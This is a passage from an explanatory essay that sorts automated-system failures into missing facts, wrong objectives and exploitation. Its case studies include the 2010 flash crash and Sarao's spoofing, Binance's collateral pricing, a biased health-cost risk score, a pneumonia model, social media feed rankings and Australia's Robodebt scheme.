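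Earlier crashes support the view that a large sale triggered the flash crash. Kyle and Obizhaeva group it with others that involved large sellers, including the 1987 crash and the market decline of January 2008, when the French bank Société Générale was selling off a rogue trader's positions.

### Orders that Sarao meant to cancel

Five years after the crash, US authorities accused Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in west London, of contributing to it by *spoofing*, or placing orders he intended to cancel. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) explains why such orders can affect prices. Many traders, including automated ones, watch the order book, the public list of orders waiting for a match. If they see far more sell orders than buy orders, they may sell too because they expect the price to fall.

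The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016) describes Sarao's program, which typically placed five large sell orders a few price steps above the best offer. When the market moved, the program moved all five orders, usually in under half a second, so that other traders could see them but were very unlikely to trade with them. Sarao admitted that he wanted to create a "false sense of supply".

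On 6 May 2010 these orders made up 20 to 29 per cent of the sell side of the book, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). The program changed them more than 81,000 times, and only 81 contracts traded.

With information that Sarao would cancel his orders, the other programs would have had no reason to treat them as real supply. The information test is therefore positive, and removing Sarao would also have removed the false signal. His scheme was adversarial exploitation that relied on other traders' ignorance.

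Whether it caused the flash crash is much less certain. Sarao's program cancelled its orders at 2:40 p.m. Eastern time, about a minute before the steepest fall began. Aldrich and colleagues examined millisecond order-book data and found that imbalances as far from the best price as Sarao's had little or no relationship with later prices. They think it "highly unlikely" that he caused the crash, and add that even if it would not have happened without him, nobody could have foreseen that result.

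They can't entirely rule Sarao out, because they don't know how the other programs worked. Some might have looked for imbalances deep in the order book and left the market when they found one. There is no way to rerun the afternoon without him and see whether the result changes.

Sarao's confession doesn't settle it either. He admitted manipulating prices and contributing to an extreme imbalance in the order book, but not causing the crash, and he had no special knowledge of how other firms' programs reacted. The court ordered him to pay more than $38 million, and another judge sentenced him to a year of home detention in 2020. Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) said only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

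### The price of trading with someone who knows more

A market maker, who stands ready to buy and sell, can lose money to better-informed traders even if nobody deceives anyone. The economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom published the standard model of this in 1985. Suppose an asset is worth either 110 or 90, with equal probability. Twenty per cent of the traders who come to the market maker know the right value, so they buy if it is 110 and sell if it is 90. The others buy or sell at random.

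The asset is worth 100 on average, so 100 looks like a fair selling price. But the fact that someone wants to buy is itself evidence about the value. If the asset is worth 110, all the informed traders buy and so do half of the others, which makes the chance that the next trader buys 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. If it is worth 90, only the random buyers remain, and the chance is 0.4. A purchase therefore raises the probability of 110 from 0.5 to 0.6, and the expected value of what the market maker has just sold is

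0.6 × 110 + 0.4 × 90 = 102

A market maker who sells at 100 loses 2 per sale on average. In a typical 500 sales, 400 go to random buyers, and the market maker breaks even on those. The other 100 go to informed buyers, who pay 100 for something worth 110. The market maker loses 1,000 on those sales, which averages to 2 per sale across all 500.

Telling the market maker the true value would prevent the loss. So would removing the informed traders. If everyone traded at random, a price of 100 would break even, although the market maker would know no more about the asset than before. More generally, if the value is m + d or m − d with equal chance and a proportion q of traders are informed, the break-even selling price is

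m + q × d

Here d measures how much the market maker doesn't know, and q measures how many people can take advantage of that gap. If either is zero, selling at m costs nothing on average.

This is the best argument for treating exploitation as ignorance in the presence of an opponent. But with a good estimate of q, the market maker can also stop the loss by charging 102, without learning the asset's value or excluding any traders. Random buyers then pay 2 too much on average. So the mistake in charging 100 is better described as a false belief about the other traders than as ignorance of the asset's value.

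If a market maker has no idea how many traders are informed, and all of them might be, the only safe prices are 110 for selling and 90 for buying, because informed traders gain nothing by trading at those prices. This is one reason market makers might withdraw during an unexplained fall in prices.

In real markets the advantage may last only a second or so. Kirilenko and colleagues found that on the three days before the flash crash, high-frequency traders made about 34 per cent of purchases made by accepting the best available offer. Their share was 58 per cent just before the best offer rose and 15 per cent just after. This pattern fits sniping, in which fast traders accept an out-of-date price before whoever posted it can change it. The data contain trades but not the messages that preceded them, so they can't show what information the fast traders were using.

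A sniper uses true information that the market maker lacks, while Sarao supplied false information. Both methods work because orders can reveal information about an asset's value. In the model, the market maker should raise the selling price from 102 to about 103.85 after one purchase, because a second purchase would be further evidence that the asset is worth 110. Someone who never learned from orders would be immune to spoofing but would keep losing to informed traders.

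### Exploits that need no missing fact

The idea that exploitation is just an opponent taking advantage of missing information fits less well outside examples like these. A thief can exploit the door that checks only four characters of a password, even though the machine already receives the whole password.

Opponents can exploit a bad objective in the same way. A rival that had worked out that the mutual fund's program would sell at any price could have withdrawn its own buy orders, waited for the price to fall and then bought cheaply. Giving the program data showing that the price was unusually low would not have changed what it did, because its rule did not use the price.

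Sarao's case includes a real example of a trader exploiting an exchange's rule. The Chicago exchange fills orders at the same price in the order they arrived, and an order that grows goes to the back of the queue. Sarao had a second program that added one contract to his order whenever another trader joined the queue behind it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, this let him place large orders at or near the best price with little risk that they would be filled. The exchange's computer had a complete record of his order and applied its rule correctly. It had no information about his intentions, but that information would not have changed his place in the queue. Sarao still profited only because other traders believed that his orders were real.

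The designers of the door or the exchange often did not know about the weakness, but designers are also unaware of most ordinary bugs. If not knowing about a flaw counts as context ignorance, nearly every accidental failure qualifies and the term is no longer useful.

### Binance's collateral prices

On 10 October 2025 President Trump announced 100 per cent tariffs on Chinese imports, and cryptocurrency prices fell sharply. According to Loke's *What Is October 10th?*, more than $19 billion in leveraged positions was wiped out within 24 hours. Traders open these positions partly with borrowed money and pledge assets as collateral. If the collateral loses too much value, the exchange's software closes the position automatically, a process called *liquidation*.

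Much of the argument afterwards was about the exchange Binance and three tokens its customers used as collateral. USDe is designed to be worth one dollar. WBETH and BNSOL represent holdings of the cryptocurrencies ether and solana, so their prices should stay close to those of the underlying coins. 1Token's *Binance Assets Depeg Amid Market Volatility* gives that night's lows on Binance as about $431 for WBETH, when ether never fell below $3,435, and about $35 for BNSOL, against $169 for solana. USDe fell to 65 cents.

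Critics blame the design of Binance's software. The Defiant's *Is Binance to Blame?* reports that the exchange valued collateral at the prices on its own market, without checking busier exchanges. The price of USDe barely moved on one of those, Curve Finance. Haseeb Qureshi, a partner at the crypto investment firm Dragonfly, said Binance had implemented its oracle badly. An oracle is the part of the system that supplies prices.

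Suppose a customer had borrowed $2,000 against one WBETH. At $431 the collateral would not cover the loan, so the software would liquidate the position, even though the loan would be safe at ether's lowest price of $3,435. If the exchange sold the collateral on its own market, the sale could push the price down further and trigger more liquidations. The mutual fund's program had a similar problem, because its own trades added to the volume that set its selling rate.

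Because the software already had an input for the value of collateral, an investigator can replace the distorted price with the value of the underlying coins without changing the liquidation rule. Customers like the one in the example would then keep their positions. This is a clearer positive result than the radar at Thule could provide, because that system had no input for the moon.

One could reasonably object that the price was accurate and the mistake was in the rule that relied on it. A lender cares about what it can get for collateral if it has to sell immediately, and on Binance's market that was about $431. The objection is weaker for WBETH and BNSOL, because holders can exchange them for the underlying coins, though perhaps not immediately. Binance's repair also supports the context-ignorance explanation here. *Binance Pays $283M to Users After Temporary Depeg* (Oramas, 2025) reports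 that the exchange switched to valuing such tokens by their conversion ratio.

The objection is stronger for USDe. The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025) reports that Binance included the tokens' redemption prices in its calculations and also added a soft price floor for USDe. A redemption price is information about what a token is worth, whereas a floor is an assumption that the token can't be worth less. If USDe lost its backing, the floor would make the software overvalue it.

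The exchange had other problems that evening. Binance's *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures* (2025) says that the main trading engines worked normally, but that some parts of the platform failed briefly after 21:18 UTC. Delays in moving money between accounts also made it harder for customers to add collateral. Oramas's account adds that strain on the platform blocked market makers and hampered the trading that normally keeps prices similar across exchanges. If so, the failure partly resembled Knight's, because a technical fault helped make the price a poor guide to value.

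Binance has not been consistent about this. CryptoRank's *Binance Co-CEO Breaks Silence, Provides Insight on October 10 Liquidation Event* reports that Richard Teng, its co-CEO, later blamed outside market forces, and that the company saw no signs of internal technical failure. The October statement is probably better evidence, since Binance made it within days and was admitting something embarrassing.

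Rumours also spread that someone had attacked Binance, driven down the three tokens and caused the wider crash. Binance replied that the market reached its lowest point between 21:20 and 21:21 UTC, while the severe falls in the tokens came after 21:36. If those times are right, the tokens' collapse can't have caused the earlier fall. The times don't show whether anyone deliberately pushed the tokens down afterwards, and although an attacker could have exploited the weakness, that isn't evidence of an attack. 1Token guesses that the trouble started with the liquidation of a very large trader or with heavy repeated borrowing against USDe, neither of which requires an attack.

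Star Xu, the head of the rival exchange OKX, instead accused Binance's "irresponsible marketing campaigns" of turning an ordinary fall into a catastrophe, Loke reports. Xu had a commercial interest in saying so. If he was right, though, the main error came before any software liquidated any positions, and better prices would have prevented only part of the harm.

Binance paid about $283 million to customers who lost positions because of the three tokens. The payments covered a 40-minute window from 21:36 UTC, according to CoinGape's *Binance to Compensate Users After Ethena’s USDe Depeg During Crypto Market Crash*. They aren't directly comparable with the $19 billion, which measures the size of positions rather than customers' losses. Still, the two figures suggest that bad collateral prices explain the losses of a particular group of customers and not the crash as a whole.

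1Token notes that Binance had announced a few days earlier that it would start valuing WBETH and BNSOL by their intrinsic value, which suggests that it already knew of the problem. The missing information was available to Binance and easy to supply, so it is fair to call the omission a bad specification when deciding who was responsible.

### Which explanation each event supports

| Event | Would the missing fact have stopped the harm? | Best-supported explanation |
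|---|---|---|
| Knight, August 2012 | Yes, the count of shares already traded | Software defect that removed the count |
| Knight, October 2011 | Yes, real market data | Context ignorance after a staff error |
| Mutual fund's sell program, May 2010 | Not the price, which its rule ignored | Objective misspecification |
| Sarao's spoofing | Yes, his intention to cancel | Exploitation of other traders' ignorance |
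| Binance, October 2025 | Yes, for customers whose collateral still covered their loans | Context ignorance built in by a design choice |

The evidence is strongest for Knight's loss in 2012, where changing the code changed the result. The table's entry for the mutual fund covers why its program kept selling, since the cause of the crash itself is still disputed.

In every event where the missing fact would have helped, somebody already had it. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were filled, Knight's staff had created the test data, Sarao knew he would cancel, and Binance had already announced a better way to value two of the tokens. These are all cases of run-time ignorance. They show that a system can do harm because it lacks a fact that its owner already has, but they provide little evidence about facts that nobody had discovered.

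## Ranking failures: the wrong target or missing facts

A trading program that lacks a fact usually lacks something definite, such as a price or a share count. Ranking systems order people or posts by a score that often stands for something harder to record, such as how much care a patient needs or what a reader would like to see. If the ranking is bad, the designers may have scored the wrong thing, or they may not have known enough to score the right one. The difference is clearer in two medical systems than in social media, because hospital records show afterwards who was ill and who died.

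### Spending as a stand-in for illness

Many US health systems give extra care to patients with complex needs and use commercial software to find them. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used algorithm, which gave patients a risk score by predicting their health care costs. The sample contained about 100,000 yearly scores, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, a score in the 97th percentile or above automatically identified a patient for the extra-care programme, while patients from the 55th to the 96th needed their doctor's input.

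Black patients were much sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses on average. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the gap closed, would raise the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

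The program was good at predicting costs, the task its makers had set. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a later re-analysis, notes that it did this equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. Accurate forecasts of Black patients' costs therefore understated how much care they needed.

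Obermeyer and colleagues also trained new models on the same records and changed only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Because the inputs stayed the same, this is good evidence that the objective was at fault. The rise is smaller than in the calculation, probably because a model has to predict illness, whereas the calculation could use illnesses already on record.

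More information might even have made the ranking worse. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) trained two models to predict cost, using an artificial version of the hospital data. Obermeyer and colleagues had released this version to protect patients' privacy. One model used 150 pieces of information about each patient, and the other used 128, leaving out past spending and demographic details. The smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, whatever the size of the programme, and it selected more Black patients.

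To see why, suppose two patients are equally ill, but one finds it easier to see a doctor and has spent more in the past. Past spending helps to predict future spending, so a model that uses it ranks that patient higher, although both have the same need. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this for models in which the extra input has a linear effect. Leaving an input out improves predictions of the true outcome if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, the input rises with the stand-in but falls with the true outcome, or the reverse. Leaving it out also helps if the input is unrelated to the true outcome.

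Some writers treat the case as a failure of knowledge instead. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that the developers may not have realised how far unequal access would distort a score based on cost, and that doctors may not have known that a Black patient's low score could reflect too little past treatment. In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) want designers to build causal models that include access to care. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the designers relied on the false domain assumption that patients who cost the same are equally ill.

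That may well be true, but it describes what the designers didn't know when they built the program. If the running program had been given data on how easily each patient could see a doctor, but was still set to predict cost, it would have predicted low costs for underserved patients even more accurately. The information test is therefore negative. Cost was the wrong target for the patients and for any programme meant to help those with the greatest medical need, even if it was the right one for an insurer that wanted to find expensive patients.

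### Asthma as a good sign

In the mid-1990s, US researchers tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount that one program learned the strange rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

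Nobody was harmed, because the researchers noticed the rule before using any model on patients. They couldn't see what else their more accurate neural network had learned, so they chose a simpler model they could inspect and correct. Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on records of 14,199 patients, about 11 per cent of whom had died, and the asthma pattern appeared again. The new model also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective. Caruana and colleagues suspect early or aggressive treatment explains these patterns too. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana says the old neural network had probably learned something similar about chest pain and heart disease without anyone noticing.

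Suppose, using invented numbers, that pneumonia patients with asthma have a 5 per cent chance of dying in intensive care and a 20 per cent chance at home. Nearly all of them went to intensive care, so the records show a death rate of about 5 per cent. A model trained on those records would rate them as safe to send home, where their risk is 20 per cent. The hospital's aim of preventing deaths was right, and the model described the data correctly, but it lacked the information that the low death rate depended on intensive care, which its advice would take away. Like Richens and Everitt's doctor on the new ward, the model needed information about cause and effect.

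Someone could still call this a wrong target, because the model predicted death under the care patients had received, whereas the hospital needed the risk of death without that care. One repair Caruana and colleagues mention is to relabel the asthma patients in the data as if they had died, which changes the target but not the inputs. They point out that this relabeling confuses care with death.

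But a better target alone would not have been enough. Even if the designers had chosen exactly the right one, the chance of dying if treated at home, the records would still have contained hardly any asthma patients treated at home, and hospitals cannot ethically withhold care to find out. Someone would have to supply the answer from medical knowledge, as doctors do when they edit the asthma term in the readable model by hand. Obermeyer and colleagues, by contrast, could improve the care-management score with data the hospital already had.

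The same problem limits the information test. Adding a column for intensive care would show that asthma patients had received it, but not what would have happened without it. Dropping asthma from the inputs would help, because asthma is associated with fewer deaths in the records but more deaths at home. The rule that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved covers this case. Without that input, the model would score these patients much like everyone else, which is safer but still understates their risk. "Missing causal context" is a fair diagnosis, as long as it includes facts that no input available to the running system could have supplied.

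### Facebook's points for conversation

Social media feeds also use stand-ins for their goals. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains that a computer can't use a goal as broad as keeping users entertained to decide which post to show someone at a given moment. Platforms therefore predict things they can count, such as likes, comments and time spent, which the industry calls *engagement*.

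In January 2018 Facebook changed its feed to promote what it called "meaningful social interactions". *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes the change using internal company documents. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he wanted people to interact more with friends and family because research had found this better for their well-being than passively watching videos. He expected time on the site to fall. The documents also show a less public motive. Comments, likes and reshares had been declining, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

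Facebook measured success with a points system. A like earned one point, and an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five. A significant comment, a message or a reshare with text earned 30. The company adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before those adjustments, a holiday photo with 200 likes would earn 200 points, while an article with 20 likes, 20 angry emoji reactions and 20 significant comments would earn 720 (20 + 100 + 600).

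The company had some evidence for these choices. KEYT, a Californian television station, reports that Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful. Respondents cared more about who they interacted with than about the type of interaction. Facebook gave reactions five times the value of a like. According to Nieman Lab (2021), it treated the extra step of choosing an emoji as a sign that a post had made a greater emotional impression, although that impression could be a bad one.

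Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, and the decline in comments slowed. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many felt that their feeds had got worse. Researchers at the company found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* (2019) describes an outside analysis of news on the site, which found a rise in articles on divisive topics and that the angry reaction dominated many pages.

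This evidence is limited because Hagey and Horwitz worked from selected documents and some complaints came from people with an interest in the outcome. For example, the head of BuzzFeed, an online publisher whose traffic had fallen by 13 per cent, told Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. Facebook replied that political divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before it existed. Comparing users' feeds under different rankings avoids part of this dispute, because the comparison does not depend on how divided the country already was.

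### What users say about their feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) made such a comparison on Twitter, now X, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The participants then answered questions about every tweet, in random order, without being told to compare the two feeds.

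The table shows the difference Twitter's ranking made, in standard deviations (a measure of how much answers normally vary). By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Participants' answers about the tweets | Engagement ranking compared with most recent |
|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Author expresses hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
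| Reader wants to see tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking. Yet they liked its selection only slightly more overall, and liked its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen in chronological order. Both sets of tweets came from the same users' feeds on the same day, so whom they chose to follow can't explain all of the difference.

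Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated, choosing the ten they most wanted to see. This feed contained less anger and partisanship than Twitter's. But the fall in hostility came mainly from dropping attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Ranking by what people say they want instead of by engagement would therefore remove some of the harm, but it might also leave people hearing more from those who agree with them. Because each feed drew on only about 20 tweets, the study can't show what would happen if a platform ranked everything this way.

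### Demoting hostile posts

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested whether hostile posts affect readers by changing what people saw on X. During the 2024 US election campaign, 1,256 participants completed a ten-day experiment with a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A political post counted as hostile if a language model found at least four of eight features in it, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. After the first three days, the extension moved these posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group in one experiment, and added about 11 a day to the feeds of a randomly chosen group in another. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

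Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of change in American partisan feeling. Seeing fewer hostile posts also lowered anger by about 5 points out of 100 and sadness by nearly 4 while people were using the site, but these emotional effects did not last to the final survey.

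Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant change in engagement when users saw fewer hostile posts, which suggests that a platform could demote such posts without losing much engagement. But the resharing rate was 0.46 per cent for those users and 0.74 per cent in the control group, so a larger study might find a real drop.

The experiment doesn't show that X's ranking lacked a fact. Hostile posts got no more engagement than moderate political posts, although political posts in general got more than other posts. A program that ranks only by engagement would therefore not demote a post for being hostile, even if someone labelled it as hostile. Piccardi and colleagues had to supply both the label and a rule for using it.

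Switching off a ranking algorithm may not reveal its effect either. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement and moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the algorithm off for people already using it had no comparable effect. The researchers found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following them after it was switched off.

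Neither switch changed how people felt about the opposing party, which makes it harder to say how much hostility the normal algorithm causes. This doesn't contradict Piccardi and colleagues, who changed the amount of one kind of post rather than the whole ranking.

### Three explanations for a harmful feed

Many critics say that engagement was the wrong target. The Twitter comparison supports them, because the ranking kept people on the site with political tweets they said they did not want. Choosing engagement would be objective misspecification even if a company funded by advertising considered it the right target for its business, because the readers wanted something else.

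Others blame publishers and politicians for learning to game the score. Facebook's researchers reported in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team had gone from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80 per cent negative because of the algorithm change. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks got the most engagement. This resembles adversarial exploitation, although the parties were competing for attention, not attacking Facebook. Gaming can't be the whole explanation, because Milli and colleagues found that the ranking favoured angry tweets even when it chose from what people had already written. Their study may also have underestimated the algorithm's effect, since authors who had learned what it rewards would have made the chronological feed angrier too.

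The remaining explanation is that the platforms did not know what users wanted or how a post would affect them. James Barnes, a former Facebook employee, told Hagey and Horwitz that the company had hoped to bring people closer together but did not understand how the change might backfire. Platforms would also have had difficulty in 2018 identifying hostile posts the way Piccardi and colleagues did, because that method relied on recent language models.

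Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that a platform that cared only about its users could still harm them by not knowing what they want. They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps because a guest emptied it, although the guest would rather have stopped. In their model, a person has an impulsive side that keeps scrolling whenever the last post was tempting, and a thoughtful side that decides whether to continue only when the impulsive side is not interested. The platform can measure how long the person stays, but not which side kept them there.

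Suppose someone gets value from ten posts per visit on average. Each of those is worth 1.5, and reading any post takes time worth 1. If impulse carries them one post too far, the visit is worth 15 − 11 = 4. If the platform makes its posts more tempting but no more valuable, and they read four too many, the visit is worth 15 − 14 = 1. It has grown from 11 posts to 14, which looks like success. If they read nine too many, the visit would be worth 15 − 19 = −4, and someone who could foresee that would stop visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that longer visits can also be a good sign, because some posts keep people reading by being valuable rather than tempting.

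### When the missing fact is the goal

Missing knowledge and a wrong objective are hardest to tell apart when the missing knowledge is about what users want. In the pneumonia case, the missing fact was about intensive care and the goal was survival, so the goal could be right even though the fact was missing. But if a feed's goal is to show people what they want, a mistake about what they want is both a factual error and a misstatement of the goal.

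Replies on X are an example of this. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values 715 American users said they held with the values expressed in their feeds. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship, posts from accounts people followed matched their values at 0.30. The values the algorithm promoted from among those posts scored −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats, at −0.23, than for Republicans, at −0.04, and a repeat study found a slight match for Republicans.

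Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are part of the cause. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but Democrats replied slightly more often to posts that did not fit theirs, perhaps because they were arguing. X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. The evidence on individual behaviour is thin, with 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say their explanation still needs a causal test.

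The weight a platform gives to replies when ranking posts can depend on its beliefs or its goals. Suppose a friendly reply means that a post was worth 10 to the user and an angry reply means that it was worth −10. If half of all replies are angry, the average is 0, so replies should have a weight of 0. A platform that wrongly believes only a tenth are angry would calculate a weight of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8. A platform indifferent to a post's value to users might know the true share but count an angry reply as +6 because it keeps the user on the site, giving a weight of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. Both programs would contain the number 8 and rank every post identically.

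As with the debt systems A and C, the program's choices can't show which platform's company was misinformed and which was indifferent. An investigator would have to look at what each company did after learning that half the replies were angry. The misinformed company would cut the weight to 0, and the indifferent one would leave it at 8.

Asking users what they want can supply the missing fact, but a platform that knows exactly what its users say they want must still decide whether to provide it. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the thoughtful side's wishes as the person's real ones, a choice about whose wishes count that they couldn't have discovered from behaviour. Participants in Milli and colleagues' study still accepted attacks on their political opponents when they answered thoughtfully.

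Facebook's documents allow something close to the two-platform test, because they show how the company acted after its staff reported the damage. In the spring of 2020 it gave expected resharing less weight in ranking posts about civic matters and health, after early tests showed that this slowed the spread of false content. But when staff proposed extending the change, Zuckerberg would not launch it if it meant a material loss of "meaningful social interactions", according to an internal memo from April 2020. Ignorance is therefore a plausible explanation for the original 2018 design, but a much weaker one for the parts of the ranking that Facebook kept after 2020, when it knew about the harm and was weighing it against engagement.

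## Benefits automation: what the system lacked and what officials knew

Benefits agencies can leave a fuller record than Facebook's memos, because public inquiries can demand their legal advice and question their officials. Investigators can then learn who already knew a fact the program lacked, and whether anyone decided the program should act without it.

### Robodebt's averaged fortnights

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services used to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. The scheme began with pilots in 2015, went fully online in September 2016 and continued in various forms until late 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated it and made 57 recommendations.

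The commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains the method. A program compared the income employers had reported to the tax office with the income a person had declared while on benefits. If the two differed, the person had to go online and explain why. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's total, the program divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period. It then raised a debt for any fortnight in which the averaged income was high enough to reduce the benefit.

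Suppose someone earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13, truthfully declaring no income. The employer reports A$26,000 for the year, and averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. The program would calculate that the person was entitled to only

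600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$150

and had therefore received A$450 too much each fortnight. Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of A$5,850, to which the scheme could add a 10 per cent penalty of A$585. The person owes nothing.

If an investigator enters the actual earnings of zero for those 13 fortnights, the debt disappears. The information test is therefore positive. The correction needs no new rule, because the calculation already used an income figure for each fortnight.

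Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but when earnings vary it can also be wrong in the claimant's favour. Someone who is on benefits all year and earns A$200 every second fortnight and nothing in between should lose A$50 of benefit in each of 13 fortnights, or A$650 in all. The average is A$100 a fortnight, which is too low to reduce the benefit, so the program would miss a real overpayment if the person had not declared the money.

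In Zave and Jackson's terms, the scheme relied on the domain assumption that people on benefits earn steadily. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor, analysed the departments' data for the Royal Commission and found that almost nobody who received income had completely stable earnings (ANU Reporter, *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*). Many people were also on benefits for only part of the year. Whiteford points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially badly placed because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

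The program also had ordinary defects. According to the overview in Tasmanian Times, it sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and sometimes counted the same earnings twice because it failed to match an employer's name. But fixing those defects would not have helped the person in the example, whose false debt came from the averaging that the department requested.

Robodebt's official purpose was to recover overpayments, and the law based entitlement on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. A demand to someone who owed nothing was wrong by both standards, even if, as one can object, the scheme's real objective was to save money. The government expected the package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt, and a false debt that somebody paid would count towards that. The Uber case raised the same question of which objective to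 use, because the company's pricing rule and corporate purpose pointed to different diagnoses. Whether the people running Robodebt cared that such demands were wrong is a separate question, which can't be settled from the program's code.

### What officials knew about averaging

Before Robodebt, the department's compliance officers obtained the missing fact. They examined about 20,000 mismatched files a year, contacted the person and, if necessary, used legal powers to get detailed pay records from the employer. Robodebt was supposed to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. That would have taken about 43 years at the old rate, so the savings depended on not making those enquiries.

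In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at another department, Social Services, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and a policy adviser there warned that debts calculated this way might be wrong. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that the Royal Commission found no evidence that this advice reached Human Services at the time. But by February 2015 Human Services knew that Social Services considered a change in the law necessary, because it told two ministers so.

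One of the ministers agreed that the departments should work on the necessary changes. But by 3 March, the proposal for Cabinet said no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging and falsely said that the way of assessing income would not change. The Royal Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved could have thought the plan no longer used averaging. The number of planned reviews had not changed, and the expected savings had fallen only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion.

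The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet submission. It also found that Serena Wilson of Social Services had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. It called both acts serious corrupt conduct, but concluded that there was not enough admissible evidence to prove a criminal offence. It found that the other four, including the former minister Scott Morrison and the former head of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

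These findings show that not everyone involved made an honest mistake, but they don't establish that everyone knew and lied. People who might have stopped the scheme also lacked facts. The Cabinet committee that approved it read a proposal that did not mention averaging. The Ombudsman concluded in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law, but one of the main witnesses in the investigation had been misleading.

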